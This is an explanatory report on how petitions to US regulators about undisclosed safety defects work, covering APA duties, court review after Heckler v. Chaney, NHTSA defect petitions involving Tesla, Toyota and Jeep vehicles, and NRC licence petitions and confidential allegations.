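# Petitions to regulators about undisclosed safety defects, from cars and reactors to frontier AI

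## What a petition to a regulator is and what it can ask for

A petition to a regulator is a formal written request that a public agency take a specific action, made under a procedure that governs how the agency handles it. Consumers, engineers, advocacy groups, state governments and rival companies all file them. In the United States, a petition may seek the recall of a car, the suspension of a reactor's licence, a warning on a drug or a limit on an industrial chemical. Many petitions rely on public information, such as crash reports or published studies. Petitions are harder when they concern an unpublished defect, meaning a safety fault that is not yet public, no matter who knows about it. This difficulty is especially relevant to frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, because their developers do much of the safety testing in private.

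A regulator owes a petitioner a decision and some reasons for it. Unless a particular law provides otherwise, it has no such duty to someone who files a complaint, which is a report of a suspected violation or danger. Staff may log the complaint, match it with similar ones or open an investigation because of it, and the sender may never learn what they did.

Whistleblower reports come from insiders, usually employees, and the laws on them deal mainly with retaliation. An insider can keep her job and still never learn what the regulator did with her report. A vulnerability report, the usual form of warning in computer security, goes to the maker of the product, who decides whether to fix the fault and when to disclose it. A lawsuit produces a reasoned answer from a judge, but in an American federal court the plaintiff must first show a concrete injury that the court can remedy, which a petitioner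 generally need not do. The same person can use several of these routes at once. A document counts as a petition if the regulator owes the sender a reasoned answer, whatever the document is called.

A petition can ask a regulator for enforcement or for rulemaking. An enforcement petition asks it to act against a particular product or company, for example by opening an investigation or ordering a recall. A rulemaking petition asks it to make, change or repeal a general rule. *Petitions for Rulemaking*, a bulletin from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, counts interpretive rules and policy statements as rules, so a petitioner can also ask an agency to change how it reads a law it already enforces. Someone worried about one faulty product will naturally want enforcement, since a new rule covers a whole class of products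 and can take years to write. However, American courts give much more help to petitioners who ask for rulemaking.

### What American law requires of every agency

Congress set out the general duties in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA). The act is now part of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, the collection of federal statutes, so lawyers cite its sections as "5 U.S.C." followed by a section number. Four of its provisions matter to a petitioner.

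Under 5 U.S.C. 553(e), every agency must give any "interested person" the right to petition it to issue, amend or repeal a rule. There is no equivalent general right to petition for enforcement. Section 555(b) requires an agency to conclude a matter presented to it within a reasonable time. If the agency denies a written petition or other request, in whole or in part, section 555(e) requires it to give prompt notice with a brief statement of the grounds. It may omit the grounds only if it is affirming an earlier denial or if the denial is self-explanatory. If the agency fails to act, 5 U.S.C. 706(1) requires a reviewing court to compel action "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". A petitioner who wins such a suit typically gets a decision on the petition, which may still be a denial.

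These provisions set no fixed deadline and almost no procedure. According to ACUS Recommendation 86-6, the APA does not specify how agencies must receive, consider or dispose of rulemaking petitions, although it calls for them to set up and publish procedures. The details therefore vary by product. For car defects, for example, Congress has set a deadline of 120 days. The Environmental Protection Agency's web page *Administrative Petitions for Rulemaking* likewise distinguishes the general APA right from the extra petition rights that some environmental statutes give.

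Section 555(e) is also limited to requests made "in connection with any agency proceeding", and a person who asks a regulator to open an investigation is often writing because no proceeding exists. Unlike a rulemaking petitioner, an enforcement petitioner who has only the general law to rely on cannot be sure of getting reasons if the petition is denied. Enforcement petitioners therefore depend heavily on any special procedure that Congress or the agency has created for the product.

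### From filing to court

A petition usually goes through six stages, starting with filing, though agencies merge or skip some of them. The Department of the Interior's *Title 43* rules are a typical short example of filing requirements for rulemaking. Any person may write to the Secretary of the Interior, and the petition must either identify the rule to repeal or supply the text of the proposed rule, and give reasons. An enforcement petition would instead name the product, describe the fault and attach any evidence the sender has. Staff then screen the petition to check that it concerns something the agency regulates and asks for an action the agency can take. They may treat a request that fails either check as an ordinary complaint.

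The regulator then conducts a technical review, its first study of the petition, to decide whether to grant the request. Neither the review nor the decision settles whether the defect exists. If the regulator grants the petition, it will begin what the petition asks for, often an investigation, which may well find that the product is sound. A denial closes the matter unless the petitioner returns with more evidence or goes to court.

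The general law has few rules on publication. Section 555(e) requires the agency to notify the petitioner, but not anyone else. So whether the public sees the petition, the evidence or the reply depends on the agency's own rules and on the statute for that product.

The petition behind the Supreme Court's *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007) shows how long the process can take. On 20 October 1999, a group of 19 private organisations asked the EPA to regulate greenhouse gas emissions from new motor vehicles. Fifteen months later the agency invited public comment, and received more than 50,000 comments over the next five months. It denied the petition on 8 September 2003, nearly four years after the filing. A federal appeals court upheld the denial in 2005. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling on 2 April 2007, almost seven and a half years after the filing, and sent the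 petition back to the agency for a new decision.

Court review, where it exists, is also open to fewer people than petitioning is. ACUS (2014) describes a low bar for petitioning and a higher one for standing, which a plaintiff must show before a federal court will hear the case. The plaintiff needs a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that traces to the defendant's conduct and that a favourable ruling would probably redress. In the greenhouse gas case, one of the three appeals judges thought the petitioners had shown no injury particular to themselves. The Supreme Court disagreed, relying on the position of Massachusetts, a state that owned coastal land and was losing it to rising seas. Massachusetts had not been among the original petitioners. A private group worried about a danger that has not yet hurt anyone in particular could have a harder time showing standing.

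### Why courts rarely review a refusal to enforce

The leading case began with a request to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from death row prisoners in Oklahoma and Texas, which had both adopted lethal injection. The prisoners argued that the FDA had approved the drugs for medical purposes only, that nobody had tested them for executions, and that untrained staff were likely to administer them in ways that would not cause the quick and painless death intended. They asked the agency to put warnings on the labels, write to manufacturers and prison administrators, seize the drugs from state prisons, and recommend prosecuting anyone who knowingly supplied or bought them for executions.

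The FDA Commissioner refused. He doubted that the agency had jurisdiction and said that, even if it did, it had discretion to leave such matters alone. He wrote that the agency generally took enforcement action over unapproved uses of approved drugs only when it saw a serious danger to public health or a blatant scheme to defraud. The prisoners sued and lost, then won on appeal by two votes to one. The appeals court found a standard for reviewing the refusal in an FDA policy statement, which said the agency was "obligated" to investigate widespread or dangerous unapproved uses.

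The Supreme Court reversed. In *Heckler v. Chaney*, Justice Rehnquist (1985), writing for eight of the nine justices, held that courts presumptively may not review an agency's decision not to enforce. The APA excludes from review actions the law commits to agency discretion, and he placed refusals to enforce within that exclusion.

He gave several reasons. An agency deciding whether to pursue a violation must consider not only whether the violation occurred, but also whether its money is better spent elsewhere, whether it would win, whether the action fits its wider policy and whether it has the staff to act at all. Courts are poorly placed to second-guess that balance. An agency that declines to act also does not use coercive power against anyone's liberty or property, which is the power courts most often exist to check. When an agency does act, its action gives judges something definite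 to examine. A refusal to enforce also resembles a prosecutor's decision not to indict, which American courts have long left to the executive.

The presumption does not apply where Congress has written guidelines for the agency's enforcement choices. Rehnquist pointed to *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975), in which a union member had challenged a union election. The labour statute provided that the Secretary of Labor "shall investigate" such a complaint and, on finding probable cause, "shall" sue. This wording removed the Secretary's discretion, so a court could review his refusal to sue. All the justices in *Dunlop* had also agreed that the Secretary owed the union member a statement of reasons, so the complaint effectively functioned as a petition. The food and drug statute contained no comparable language and only "authorized" investigations. The policy statement that had persuaded the appeals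 court was vague and belonged to a rule that the FDA never adopted.

The ruling did not settle what happens when an agency refuses to act solely because it believes it lacks jurisdiction, or when its general policy of inaction is so extreme that it abandons its statutory duty. Justice Brennan, who joined the opinion, added refusals that violate constitutional rights, refusals to enforce a regulation still in force, and non-enforcement in return for a bribe. These possible exceptions are narrow, and none covers an ordinary petitioner who thinks the regulator has misjudged a danger.

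Justice Marshall agreed that the FDA should win but rejected the majority's reasoning. He would have reviewed the refusal on its merits, with deference, and upheld it because the agency had given an adequate reason, which was that it had more pressing problems than a practice that affected about 200 people. He objected that the majority's presumption could let a refusal escape review even if the agency's talk of scarce resources was a sham or the agency had simply ignored the request. He also disputed the comparison with prosecutors, arguing that a prosecutor looks back at a completed crime, whereas a person who asks for safe drugs or a safe nuclear plant is trying to prevent a future injury. The majority essentially replied that Congress should decide whether courts should police lax enforcement, and that Congress can write a statute accordingly.

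The two approaches lead to the same result when an agency really is short of staff, but they differ when its stated reason is false or missing. The difference matters most to people who suspect an undisclosed defect, because they seldom have the documents that would expose a bad reason, and a lawsuit is one of the few ways to obtain them.

### Why a refusal to make a rule is different

*Heckler* did not cover rulemaking petitions, since the prisoners accepted that they wanted only enforcement. Marshall complained that the majority never explained why the two kinds of petition should be treated differently when both seek protection from future harm. The Supreme Court explained 22 years later, in the greenhouse gas case, that refusals to make a rule are less frequent than refusals to enforce, more often depend on law than on fact, and require formalities that include a public explanation. Those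 points concern how easily a judge can review a refusal. They do not really answer Marshall, who was concerned about the person exposed to the danger, because that person has the same stake in both kinds of refusal.

Review of this kind is still, in the Court's words, "extremely limited" and "highly deferential". The EPA lost because of the reasons it gave. It had argued that the Clean Air Act gave it no power over greenhouse gases and that using such power would be unwise even if it existed. The Court rejected both arguments by five votes to four. It held that the Act's definition of an air pollutant plainly covered these gases, and that the agency could base its judgment only on whether the emissions contribute to pollution that may endanger health or welfare. The EPA had instead cited voluntary programmes, the President's negotiations with developing countries and its dislike of a piecemeal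 approach. If the science was too uncertain for a judgment, the agency had to say so, and it had not.

The Court required the EPA to base its reasons on the statute, but did not order it to regulate. The Court could rely on a provision of the Clean Air Act that expressly allows such challenges, so the case is weaker authority for petitions under statutes that lack a similar provision. Congress can go further and let a court decide the matter afresh on the evidence, without deferring to the regulator, as it has done for certain petitions about chemicals.

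### Three kinds of unpublished defect

A right to an answer from the regulator helps only people who know enough about a defect to ask, and whether they do depends on who holds that information.

Suppose the manufacturer's endurance tests show the thermostat sticking after two years of use, and the company files the results away, so that only it knows about the defect. An outsider has almost nothing to put in a petition. He can point to outward signs, such as a run of house fires, but the regulator can fairly reply that heaters cause fires for many reasons. He needs the regulator to investigate and use its legal powers to demand the test results, but *Heckler* shields a decision not to investigate from review. An employee could supply the results, at some risk to herself.

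Suppose instead that the company has reported the fault to the regulator, which must by law keep the report confidential. Outside the company, only the regulator knows about the defect. A petitioner would not have to convince the agency that the fault is real, but he has no particular reason to write. If he does, the agency will judge his petition against a file he cannot read, and its brief statement of grounds need not reveal what the file contains. An order to investigate would do little for him. He needs disclosure, which is a different request and often falls under a different law.

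In the last case, only an outsider knows about the defect. Suppose an electrician takes a heater apart and finds that it keeps running after it tips over. She has the evidence, so her petition can be specific, but the regulator has to trust her test or repeat it, and the maker will probably dispute her method. Filing can also make the fault public, because some agencies post the petitions they receive. Publicity is mostly good for a heater fault, because owners can unplug the heater, but if other people could exploit the fault, a public petition might cause the harm she wants to prevent. She would then need a way to file confidentially that still obliged the regulator to answer.

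## Car defects: petitions to the US road safety regulator

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the US Department of Transportation, sets vehicle safety standards and can order manufacturers to recall and repair cars with safety defects. A safety defect is a fault in design, construction or performance that creates an unreasonable risk to safety. Congress has given people who petition NHTSA three things that the general law does not: an express right to ask for enforcement, a fixed deadline for a decision and a published explanation of any refusal.

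### How the procedure works

Under 49 USC 30162, any interested person, whether or not they own the car, may petition the Secretary of Transportation to begin a proceeding. The petition can request rulemaking, to create a new safety standard, or enforcement, through an investigation into whether a manufacturer must recall a vehicle. It must state facts that the petitioner believes make the standard or order necessary, and briefly describe the order requested.

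NHTSA's regulations, in Part 552 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, set out the petition procedure and require the sender's name and address. In September 2019 Brian Sparks wrote to NHTSA about 110 incidents in which Teslas had allegedly accelerated on their own. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2021), the closing summary from its Office of Defects Investigation (ODI), the agency did not accept his letter as a petition because he had left out his name and address. The deadline started to run only when he filed properly on 19 December. An employee who wants to hide her identity from the agency therefore cannot use this procedure, although she can still send a complaint.

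Staff then carry out the technical review. They may rely only on the petition and NHTSA's existing files, or collect more information from the manufacturer and others. They may also hold a public meeting, where anyone interested can present views and evidence but nobody can cross-examine witnesses.

After the review, NHTSA grants or denies the petition. The regulation allows it to consider, among other factors, its resources, its priorities and its chances of winning any lawsuit that an order might provoke. NHTSA can therefore deny a petition because it has more urgent work, even when the fault may well be real.

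The agency must notify the petitioner of its decision within 120 days of receiving the petition. If it grants a defect petition, its Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) promptly opens an investigation. If the agency denies the petition, it must publish its reasons in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, within 45 days of the denial.

### Two petitions about sudden acceleration in Teslas

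Sparks asked NHTSA to recall every Tesla Model S, Model X and Model 3 built since 2013. Most of his evidence came from the agency's complaint database. In his petition and later submissions, he cited 232 separate complaints, 203 of which reported crashes. He also submitted an outside analysis of one crash, which proposed that an electronic fault had made the brake pedal behave like an accelerator.

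The complaints showed that many drivers believed their cars had surged, but could not establish the cause. NHTSA asked Tesla for crash data and service records. Staff examined 217 crashes. For 118 of them, they had Tesla's logs, video from the car, or data from the event data recorder, which stores the last seconds before an impact. In 97 percent of the relevant crashes, the driver had pressed the accelerator to at least 85 percent of its range. In 90 percent, the driver had not braked, and in the rest the braking began less than a second before impact. NHTSA concluded that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal, and it denied the petition on 8 January 2021.

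NHTSA had no data for 99 of the 217 crashes, and much of the data it did have came from Tesla. For the crash behind the electronic theory, staff compared the log with the event data recorder and a camera video, and found that the recorder had missed a late press of the brake. They also noticed that recorder reports from several Model 3 crashes gave acceleration the wrong sign, so a car speeding up appeared to be slowing down. Tesla confirmed the error and said it had corrected its reporting software. Even a failed petition can put a previously unreported fault, other than the one alleged, on the public record.

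In March 2023 Costas Lakafossis filed a petition that blamed such mistakes on the design of the controls. When a driver releases the accelerator in a Tesla, the motor slows the car and recovers energy, so the driver can do much of the driving with one pedal. Lakafossis argued that differences like this from petrol cars make drivers more likely to press the wrong pedal. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2023), he wanted a recall of all Teslas from model year 2013 onwards to add an interlock that would require the driver to press the brake before shifting from Drive to Reverse.

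NHTSA's technical review went well beyond the petition and the paper attached to it. On 15 May 2023, NHTSA (2023) sent Tesla a letter with nine requests. It asked for counts of complaints, field reports, crashes and lawsuits, and for copies of the underlying documents and data logs. It also asked for every test, study or analysis of one-pedal driving or the alleged defect that Tesla had done, was doing or planned to do, including drafts. NHTSA warned of civil penalties of up to $26,315 per violation per day, capped at about $131.6 million for a related series of violations.

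NHTSA's power to demand information matters most when only the manufacturer knows about a defect. An outsider with a theory and a technical paper prompted the regulator to demand internal test results from Tesla before deciding whether to open an investigation. But the petitioner cannot compel NHTSA to make such a demand, and he may never see the answer. Tesla could ask for confidential treatment by submitting a complete response and a public version with the sensitive parts removed.

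NHTSA denied the petition on 18 March 2026. Its closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2026), lists 2,259,157 vehicles, up from an estimate of 1,606,437 at the opening. The agency had found only a handful of collisions that might fit the theory, and data from those cars showed that they had responded properly to their drivers. It knew of no evidence that the proposed interlock would have prevented those collisions. It also noted that most makers of electric cars offer one-pedal driving. That last reason is the weakest, because a common design can still lead drivers into error, but the crash data were better grounds for the denial.

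Claims Journal (2026) reported that the decision removed the immediate risk of a large recall for Tesla. Granting the petition would only have opened an investigation, so the risk was less immediate than this suggests. NHTSA also said it would continue to review new information, so it could still return to the subject after the denial.

### Petitions based on a single car

A petition based on one car depends heavily on whether other owners have reported the same trouble. On 7 June 2023 Kimberlyn Hearns petitioned NHTSA about his 2019 Toyota Yaris, which had begun to lose power, sound its horn and show false warnings. He believed that strangers were attacking its electronics remotely, and had written in an earlier letter that the car was hacked, not defective. NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2024) shows that the agency nevertheless treated his filing as a defect petition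 and asked Toyota how the car connected to the outside world. Toyota replied that the car had no cellular module and could not communicate with a cellular network. NHTSA found no similar complaints about that model and denied the petition.

NHTSA gave Hearns a reasoned answer to an unlikely claim, partly by searching for similar complaints. That method works well for worn parts that fail in many cars, but it can miss rare or newly discovered faults, such as a security flaw that one person has found and nobody has yet used widely. In this case, Toyota's technical response also supported NHTSA's answer without relying on the number of complaints.

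Kevin Clouse, a Tesla owner in Georgia, petitioned NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, to investigate the mechanical door release in the 2022 Model 3. Drivers need this lever when the car loses electrical power and the normal door button stops working. According to Fortune (2025), Clouse said he had been trapped in his car in 2023. He argued that the lever was hard to find and had no label. Fortune called NHTSA's review a "probe", although the agency had not yet decided whether to investigate.

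Clouse's letter is dated 7 November 2025 (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA received it on 24 November, opened a file, DP25-002, on 23 December, and published its denial on 24 July 2026, 259 days after the date on the letter. The closing summary, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), gives two estimates of the number of cars, 179,701 and 179,031. NHTSA had found one matching complaint among these cars, and it was about Clouse's own.

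Clouse had also argued that the lever violated Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 206, which covers door locks and latches. NHTSA replied that the standard is meant to keep people from being thrown out of a car in a crash and doesn't specify where to put an emergency release or how to label it. The agency accepted that a hidden release could trap someone after a crash or fire. It granted a separate rulemaking petition, received on 4 November 2025, that asked for a standard requiring an obvious way out of every vehicle, and said rulemaking was the better way to deal with the problem.

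Electrek's *NHTSA denies Tesla door-release defect petition, opens new door rules* objected that a defect investigation could have led to a recall of existing Teslas within months. A new standard can take years and would apply only to future vehicles. Clouse had asked about cars already on the road, so for him the rulemaking was a poor substitute. Electrek also complained that NHTSA had considered the petition in isolation while investigations of the Model 3 and Model Y were open. The Model 3 "probe" appears to be the review of Clouse's own petition, but NHTSA had opened a separate investigation of Model Y door handles in September 2025, after parents reported children trapped in the back seat. NHTSA therefore already had reason to take the wider problem seriously, and counting complaints about a single model year made the evidence look weaker than it was.

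The closing summary describes a review of Clouse's material, the complaint database and other information that NHTSA already held. It mentions no request to Tesla for internal records. The regulations let NHTSA decide for each petition whether to send compulsory questions or rely on its own files.

### The Jeep fuel tank petition

On 2 October 2009, the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group that Ralph Nader and the Consumers Union founded in 1970, petitioned NHTSA to recall the 1993–2004 Jeep Grand Cherokee. The car's fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a collision from behind could rupture it. The group's *Jeep Grand Cherokee Fuel Tank* reports that a search of the federal database of fatal crashes found 172 fatal fire crashes, with 254 deaths, between 1992 and 2008. Fire was the most harmful event in 44 of those crashes, with 64 deaths.

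NHTSA granted the petition on 23 August 2010 and opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* on the grant put the number of vehicles at 3,037,000 and listed 12 complaints and ten fatal rear-impact crashes in which fire was the most harmful event. Thirteen occupants died in those crashes. The agency decides how wide an investigation will be even after it grants a petition, and its count was far lower than the petitioner's because it had chosen a narrower scope. The Center for Auto Safety (2010) objected in a letter to the agency that the investigation covered only rear impacts, counted only deaths inside the Jeeps and left out rollovers, in which the tank and its filler hose were also exposed.

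The group also pressed NHTSA to use information that the manufacturer had already filed. Car makers must send the agency regular early-warning reports, which include claims of death and injury. Clarence Ditlow, the group's director, counted 23 death and injury claims in those reports that involved fire or the fuel system in these Jeeps. He could find no sign that NHTSA had followed any of them up, and asked it to obtain the full records from Chrysler because he couldn't get them himself.

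NHTSA later upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed second stage, and added other Jeep models. It compared them with similar vehicles from other makers and found that rear impacts caused more tank failures and fires in the Grand Cherokee. In June 2013, the agency wrote to Chrysler with a "tentative" conclusion that the 1993–2004 Grand Cherokee and the 2002–2007 Jeep Liberty were defective (Safety Research & Strategies, 2013). It asked for a recall and warned that it might otherwise issue an initial decision, the formal step towards ordering one.

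A letter requesting a recall does not always lead to one. In *Motor Vehicle Safety* (1990), the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 25 investigations, covering roughly 37 million vehicles, in which NHTSA had asked for a recall and then closed the case without ordering it. In 21 of the cases, NHTSA had decided that the risk was too small to pursue. Chrysler initially refused the Jeep request as well, but later that month it agreed to recall the Liberty and the 1993–1998 Grand Cherokee. Dealers fitted trailer hitches to give the fuel tank some protection in low-speed collisions. The 1999–2004 Grand Cherokees, which the petition had also named, were not recalled.

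The petitioner therefore got part of what it wanted more than three and a half years after filing. It could use national records of fatal crashes to show a pattern without Chrysler's help. A petitioner worried about a fault that has not yet killed anyone has no such records to use.

### Late decisions and the limits of court review

NHTSA missed the 120-day deadline in all six decided cases below. The sample is too small and selective to give an overall rate. The Yaris count ends when the denial was published, so the decision may have come up to 45 days earlier.

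| Petition | Filed or received | Decided | Days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford transmissions | 6 March 1985 | 12 July 1985 | 128 | Denied |
| Jeep fuel tanks | 2 October 2009 | 23 August 2010 | 325 | Granted |
| Tesla sudden acceleration | 19 December 2019 | 8 January 2021 | 386 | Denied |
| Tesla pedal errors | 21 March 2023 | 18 March 2026 | 1,093 | Denied |
| Toyota Yaris hacking | 7 June 2023 | Published 22 November 2024 | 534 | Denied |
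| Tesla door releases | 24 November 2025 | 22 July 2026 | 240 | Denied |

Judging by its file numbers, the agency does not seem to receive many petitions. NHTSA opened DP25-002 on 23 December 2025 and DP26010 on 9 October 2026. If the numbers run in order, these were the second petition file of 2025 and the tenth of 2026. Each petition can still take a lot of work, as the crash analysis for the Sparks petition shows. Slow answers from the manufacturer may explain some delays, but NHTSA gave Tesla until 14 June 2023 to answer its questions about pedal errors. The decision was due five weeks after that date and came 32 months late.

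Section 30162 attaches no consequence to a late answer. A petition is not automatically granted after the 120-day deadline, and the petitioner gains no right to sue the manufacturer in the agency's place. She could sue the agency for unreasonable delay under general law, but that would normally win her only a decision, and she could do little about a denial.

The reason is a court case over the Ford petition in the table. NHTSA had investigated Ford transmissions that allegedly slipped out of "Park" and let cars roll away, and had settled with Ford, which agreed to notify owners. According to the D.C. Circuit in *Center for Auto Safety v. H Dole*, the Center for Auto Safety then asked for another investigation, which it said new evidence justified. NHTSA refused, and the group sued.

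The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, first ruled for the petitioners in 1987. The majority wanted judges to examine both NHTSA's stated reasons and the evidence from its technical review, while Judge Bork, who dissented, would have looked only at the stated reasons. Bork then left the court, another judge took his place, and the panel agreed to hear the case again.

In *Center for Auto Safety v. Dole* (1988), the court withdrew its earlier decision and held that it could not review the denial. It applied *Heckler v. Chaney*, the Supreme Court's ruling on agencies' refusals to enforce the law, but accepted that an agency can give judges a standard to apply by binding itself in a regulation. NHTSA's regulation at the time required it to grant a petition if there was a "reasonable possibility" that it would eventually issue the requested order. The court did not think this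 was enough, because NHTSA could also consider its resources, priorities and prospects in litigation, and the regulation gave judges no way to decide how much weight each should have.

Chief Judge Wald dissented. The majority had treated NHTSA's freedom to consider its resources as decisive, but she pointed out that the agency had not cited a lack of money or staff when it refused the Ford petition. It had said there was no new engineering evidence, and she thought judges could assess that reason against the record. Her argument also fits the later Tesla denials, since NHTSA justified them in its summaries by citing crash data, complaints and the scope of the safety standard.

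NHTSA has since made its discretion more explicit. The section on decisions, which it amended in 1995, no longer contains the "reasonable possibility" test and lists the agency's resources, priorities and litigation prospects instead. A petitioner today would have even less basis for a court challenge than the Center for Auto Safety had.

In 1989 a Senate committee approved a bill that would have let courts review denied defect petitions, but the full Senate removed the provision before passing the bill. GAO's 1990 report sets out the dispute. The Department of Transportation feared that lawsuits would take engineers and lawyers away from the investigations it had chosen to pursue. Ditlow replied that petitioners would still have to prove a denial "arbitrary and capricious", which was hard enough to discourage weak cases. He thought the main benefit would be that officials took more care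 over decisions they might have to defend in court. The record at the time favoured him on the number of cases, as only one denial had gone to court since Congress created the right to petition in 1974.

### A petition about robotaxis

On 23 September 2026 NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, which carry passengers with no human driver, exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The agency opened a file, DP26010, on 9 October. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) for the file describes the vehicles as about 1,000 2026 Model Y and Cybercab cars with the automated driving system engaged. The petitioner supplied three links to video footage. NHTSA counted four incidents, three from social media reports and one from complaints it had received, with no crashes or injuries.

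NHTSA could accept this petition without creating a special procedure for artificial intelligence, because the legal definition of a defect includes a vehicle's performance, and that covers the speed its driving software chooses. A recall can also be a software update. Infobae's *Estados Unidos investiga si los robotaxis de Tesla superan el límite* (2026) compares the case with that of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses about twenty times, and Waymo issued a voluntary software recall in December 2025.

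The opening of the file made public NHTSA's estimate of 1,000 vehicles in Tesla's robotaxi fleet. Tesla does not publish the fleet's size, and Infobae notes that independent counts in June had found only a few dozen active cars. NHTSA's estimate may include every vehicle that Tesla has certified in Texas, whether or not it is in daily use.

NHTSA has until 21 January 2027 to decide. La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (2026) reported on 19 October that the agency was still evaluating the allegations and had not opened a formal investigation. If the agency keeps to its usual pace, it will miss the January deadline.

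The evidence is thin compared with the 232 complaints that Sparks assembled, but the allegation is much easier to check. Anyone standing near a school can film a speeding car, and NHTSA can demand Tesla's logs to find out how fast it was going. In both acceleration cases, the logs indicated driver error. The Cybercab has no pedals, and Tesla cannot offer that explanation for any robotaxi.

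## Nuclear plants: requests to modify, suspend or revoke a licence

A nuclear plant in the United States cannot run without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whereas car makers certify their own vehicles and do not need NHTSA's permission to sell them. The NRC also keeps its own inspectors on site. It can stop an unsafe reactor by suspending the licence, and anyone may ask it to do so under 10 CFR 2.206, a federal regulation that has existed since the NRC's founding in 1975. The regulation is the agency's own, so the NRC has no deadline from Congress for answering these petitions, unlike NHTSA, which has one for petitions about car defects.

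### How the procedure works

A petitioner writes to the NRC's Executive Director for Operations, names the action she wants and gives the facts that support it. She can ask the NRC to modify, suspend or revoke a licence, or to take a lesser step such as issuing a notice of violation. Staff handle the request under an internal instruction, Management Directive 8.11, *Review Process for 10 CFR 2.206 Petitions* (2019).

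Staff first screen the request to decide whether it belongs in the process. The NRC's *Desktop Guide* (2021), a companion to the directive, gives them five business days for this. A request that passes goes to a Petition Review Board, a panel of managers and technical staff that includes someone from the Office of Enforcement. A senior manager chairs the board and makes its decisions. The board should meet within three weeks of the petition's assignment to an office, or as soon as possible if the petitioner requests urgent action, such as a shutdown.

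The board meets in private to make its first assessment. Staff then tell the petitioner whether her petition meets the criteria, and offer her a public meeting with the board to explain or add to it. They also invite the plant's operator, and the transcript becomes public. The petitioner can therefore hear the regulator's objections and respond before it decides whether to take up her case, which NHTSA rarely allows.

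If the board rejects the petition, the petitioner gets a closure letter with reasons. If the board accepts it, she gets an acknowledgement letter and staff begin the full review. Staff may ask the operator for a voluntary response, usually within 30 days. They remove any protected information from the response, publish it and send the petitioner a copy. They then send a proposed decision to the petitioner and the operator for comment. Finally, the head of the responsible NRC office signs a Director's Decision, which grants the request in full or in part, or denies it.

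| Step | Target | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | 5 business days | The petition and the petitioner's name, if the request stays in the process |
| Acceptance or rejection | 90 days from assignment | The transcript of any meeting with the petitioner, and a Federal Register notice if the board accepts the petition |
| Proposed decision | 120 days from the acknowledgement letter | Nothing further is required; the draft goes to the petitioner and the operator |
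| Final decision | 45 days from the end of the comment period | The decision, the comments with staff replies, and a second Federal Register notice |

The targets add up to about nine months, including the usual two weeks for comments, but they are only goals. On its public page about petitions, the NRC promises a decision "within a reasonable time" after the acknowledgement letter. The five commissioners who head the agency may review a Director's Decision within 25 days, but they will not consider a petitioner's request for a review.

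### What the board accepts and rejects

A petition must contain enough facts to justify further inquiry. It must also raise an issue that NRC staff have not already reviewed, unless the petitioner shows that the review left the issue unresolved, that its conclusion does not fit the facts in the petition, or that there is significant new information.

These criteria favour petitioners who know about an unpublished defect, because their information is more likely to be new. A petition based on NRC inspection reports or news stories can still qualify, but staff may answer it immediately with a "streamlined" decision and skip the comment stage.

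Before a request reaches the board, staff screen out spoken requests, general opposition to nuclear power, letters from mass mailings and claims without supporting facts. They also screen out matters outside the NRC's jurisdiction and issues already before the agency's judges in a hearing about the same plant. A request to change a general rule goes to the rulemaking staff. Staff may not screen out a valid safety concern just because the petitioner asked for the wrong remedy.

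The process is also closed to anyone who wants to stay anonymous or keep the petition secret. Staff must explain that both the petition and the petitioner's name will be public. If the petitioner does not accept this, staff handle the request outside the process.

### Allegations, the confidential route

That other way is often the NRC's allegations process, which mainly serves plant workers and contractors. Staff protect the identity of the person making the allegation as far as practicable, and remove information about the allegation from documents they publish or send to the operator. The person normally gets a written reply, but there is no public meeting, published draft or Director's Decision.

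Insiders submit allegations to the NRC far more often than they file petitions. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* lists 49 allegations from current and former workers, contractors and anonymous sources for the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia between January 2022 and September 2026. The NRC received only 38 petitions nationwide in fiscal years 2013 to 2016.

A petitioner cannot always choose between a petition and an allegation. If she alleges wrongdoing, which the NRC defines as a deliberate violation or careless disregard of its requirements, staff move that part of her petition into the allegations process. They will tell her about the transfer but not about any investigation that follows. If staff have already reviewed an issue as an allegation, the board will not accept a petition about it, although staff will publish their conclusion without mentioning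 the allegation. An engineer who reports a fault confidentially and is unhappy with the reply may therefore be unable to petition about it.

### How often petitions succeed

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's 10 CFR 2.206 Petition Review Process* (2017) found that the agency had not issued an order in response to any of those 38 petitions. The auditors concluded that staff generally followed their instructions but the instructions were unclear. Some staff called the criteria subjective. One criterion, for example, let them reject a petition if a "proceeding" was under way, but did not define the word. Some petitioners thought the process was biased because the staff who had made a decision could also judge a petition challenging it.

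The auditors examined four petitions closely and found that staff had missed several targets. Staff had contacted one petitioner 26 days late and issued two proposed decisions 23 and 56 days late. Some staff had spent more than 150 hours on a single petition, about four weeks of one person's time, which does not seem excessive for a request that could shut down a reactor. The more serious criticism was that the NRC had no record of the periodic assessments of the process it had promised. The 2019 directive revised the criteria, but a board still has to judge whether the facts justify further inquiry.

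Petitions that cover many plants can take much longer. On 13 April 2011, a month after the Fukushima accident in Japan, the campaign group Beyond Nuclear asked for action on 21 American boiling-water reactors. The NRC (2011) replied by letter eight months later, but the Director's Decision, announced in *In the Matter of All Operating Reactor Licensees with Mark I Containments* (NRC, 2015), took more than three and a half years. The Union of Concerned Scientists petitioned about similar reactors in July 2011 and waited over four years for the decision announced in *In the Matter of All Operating Reactor Licensees* (NRC, 2015). Meanwhile, the NRC was reviewing its safety requirements after Fukushima. The directive now lets staff suspend work on a petition while they finish a related review.

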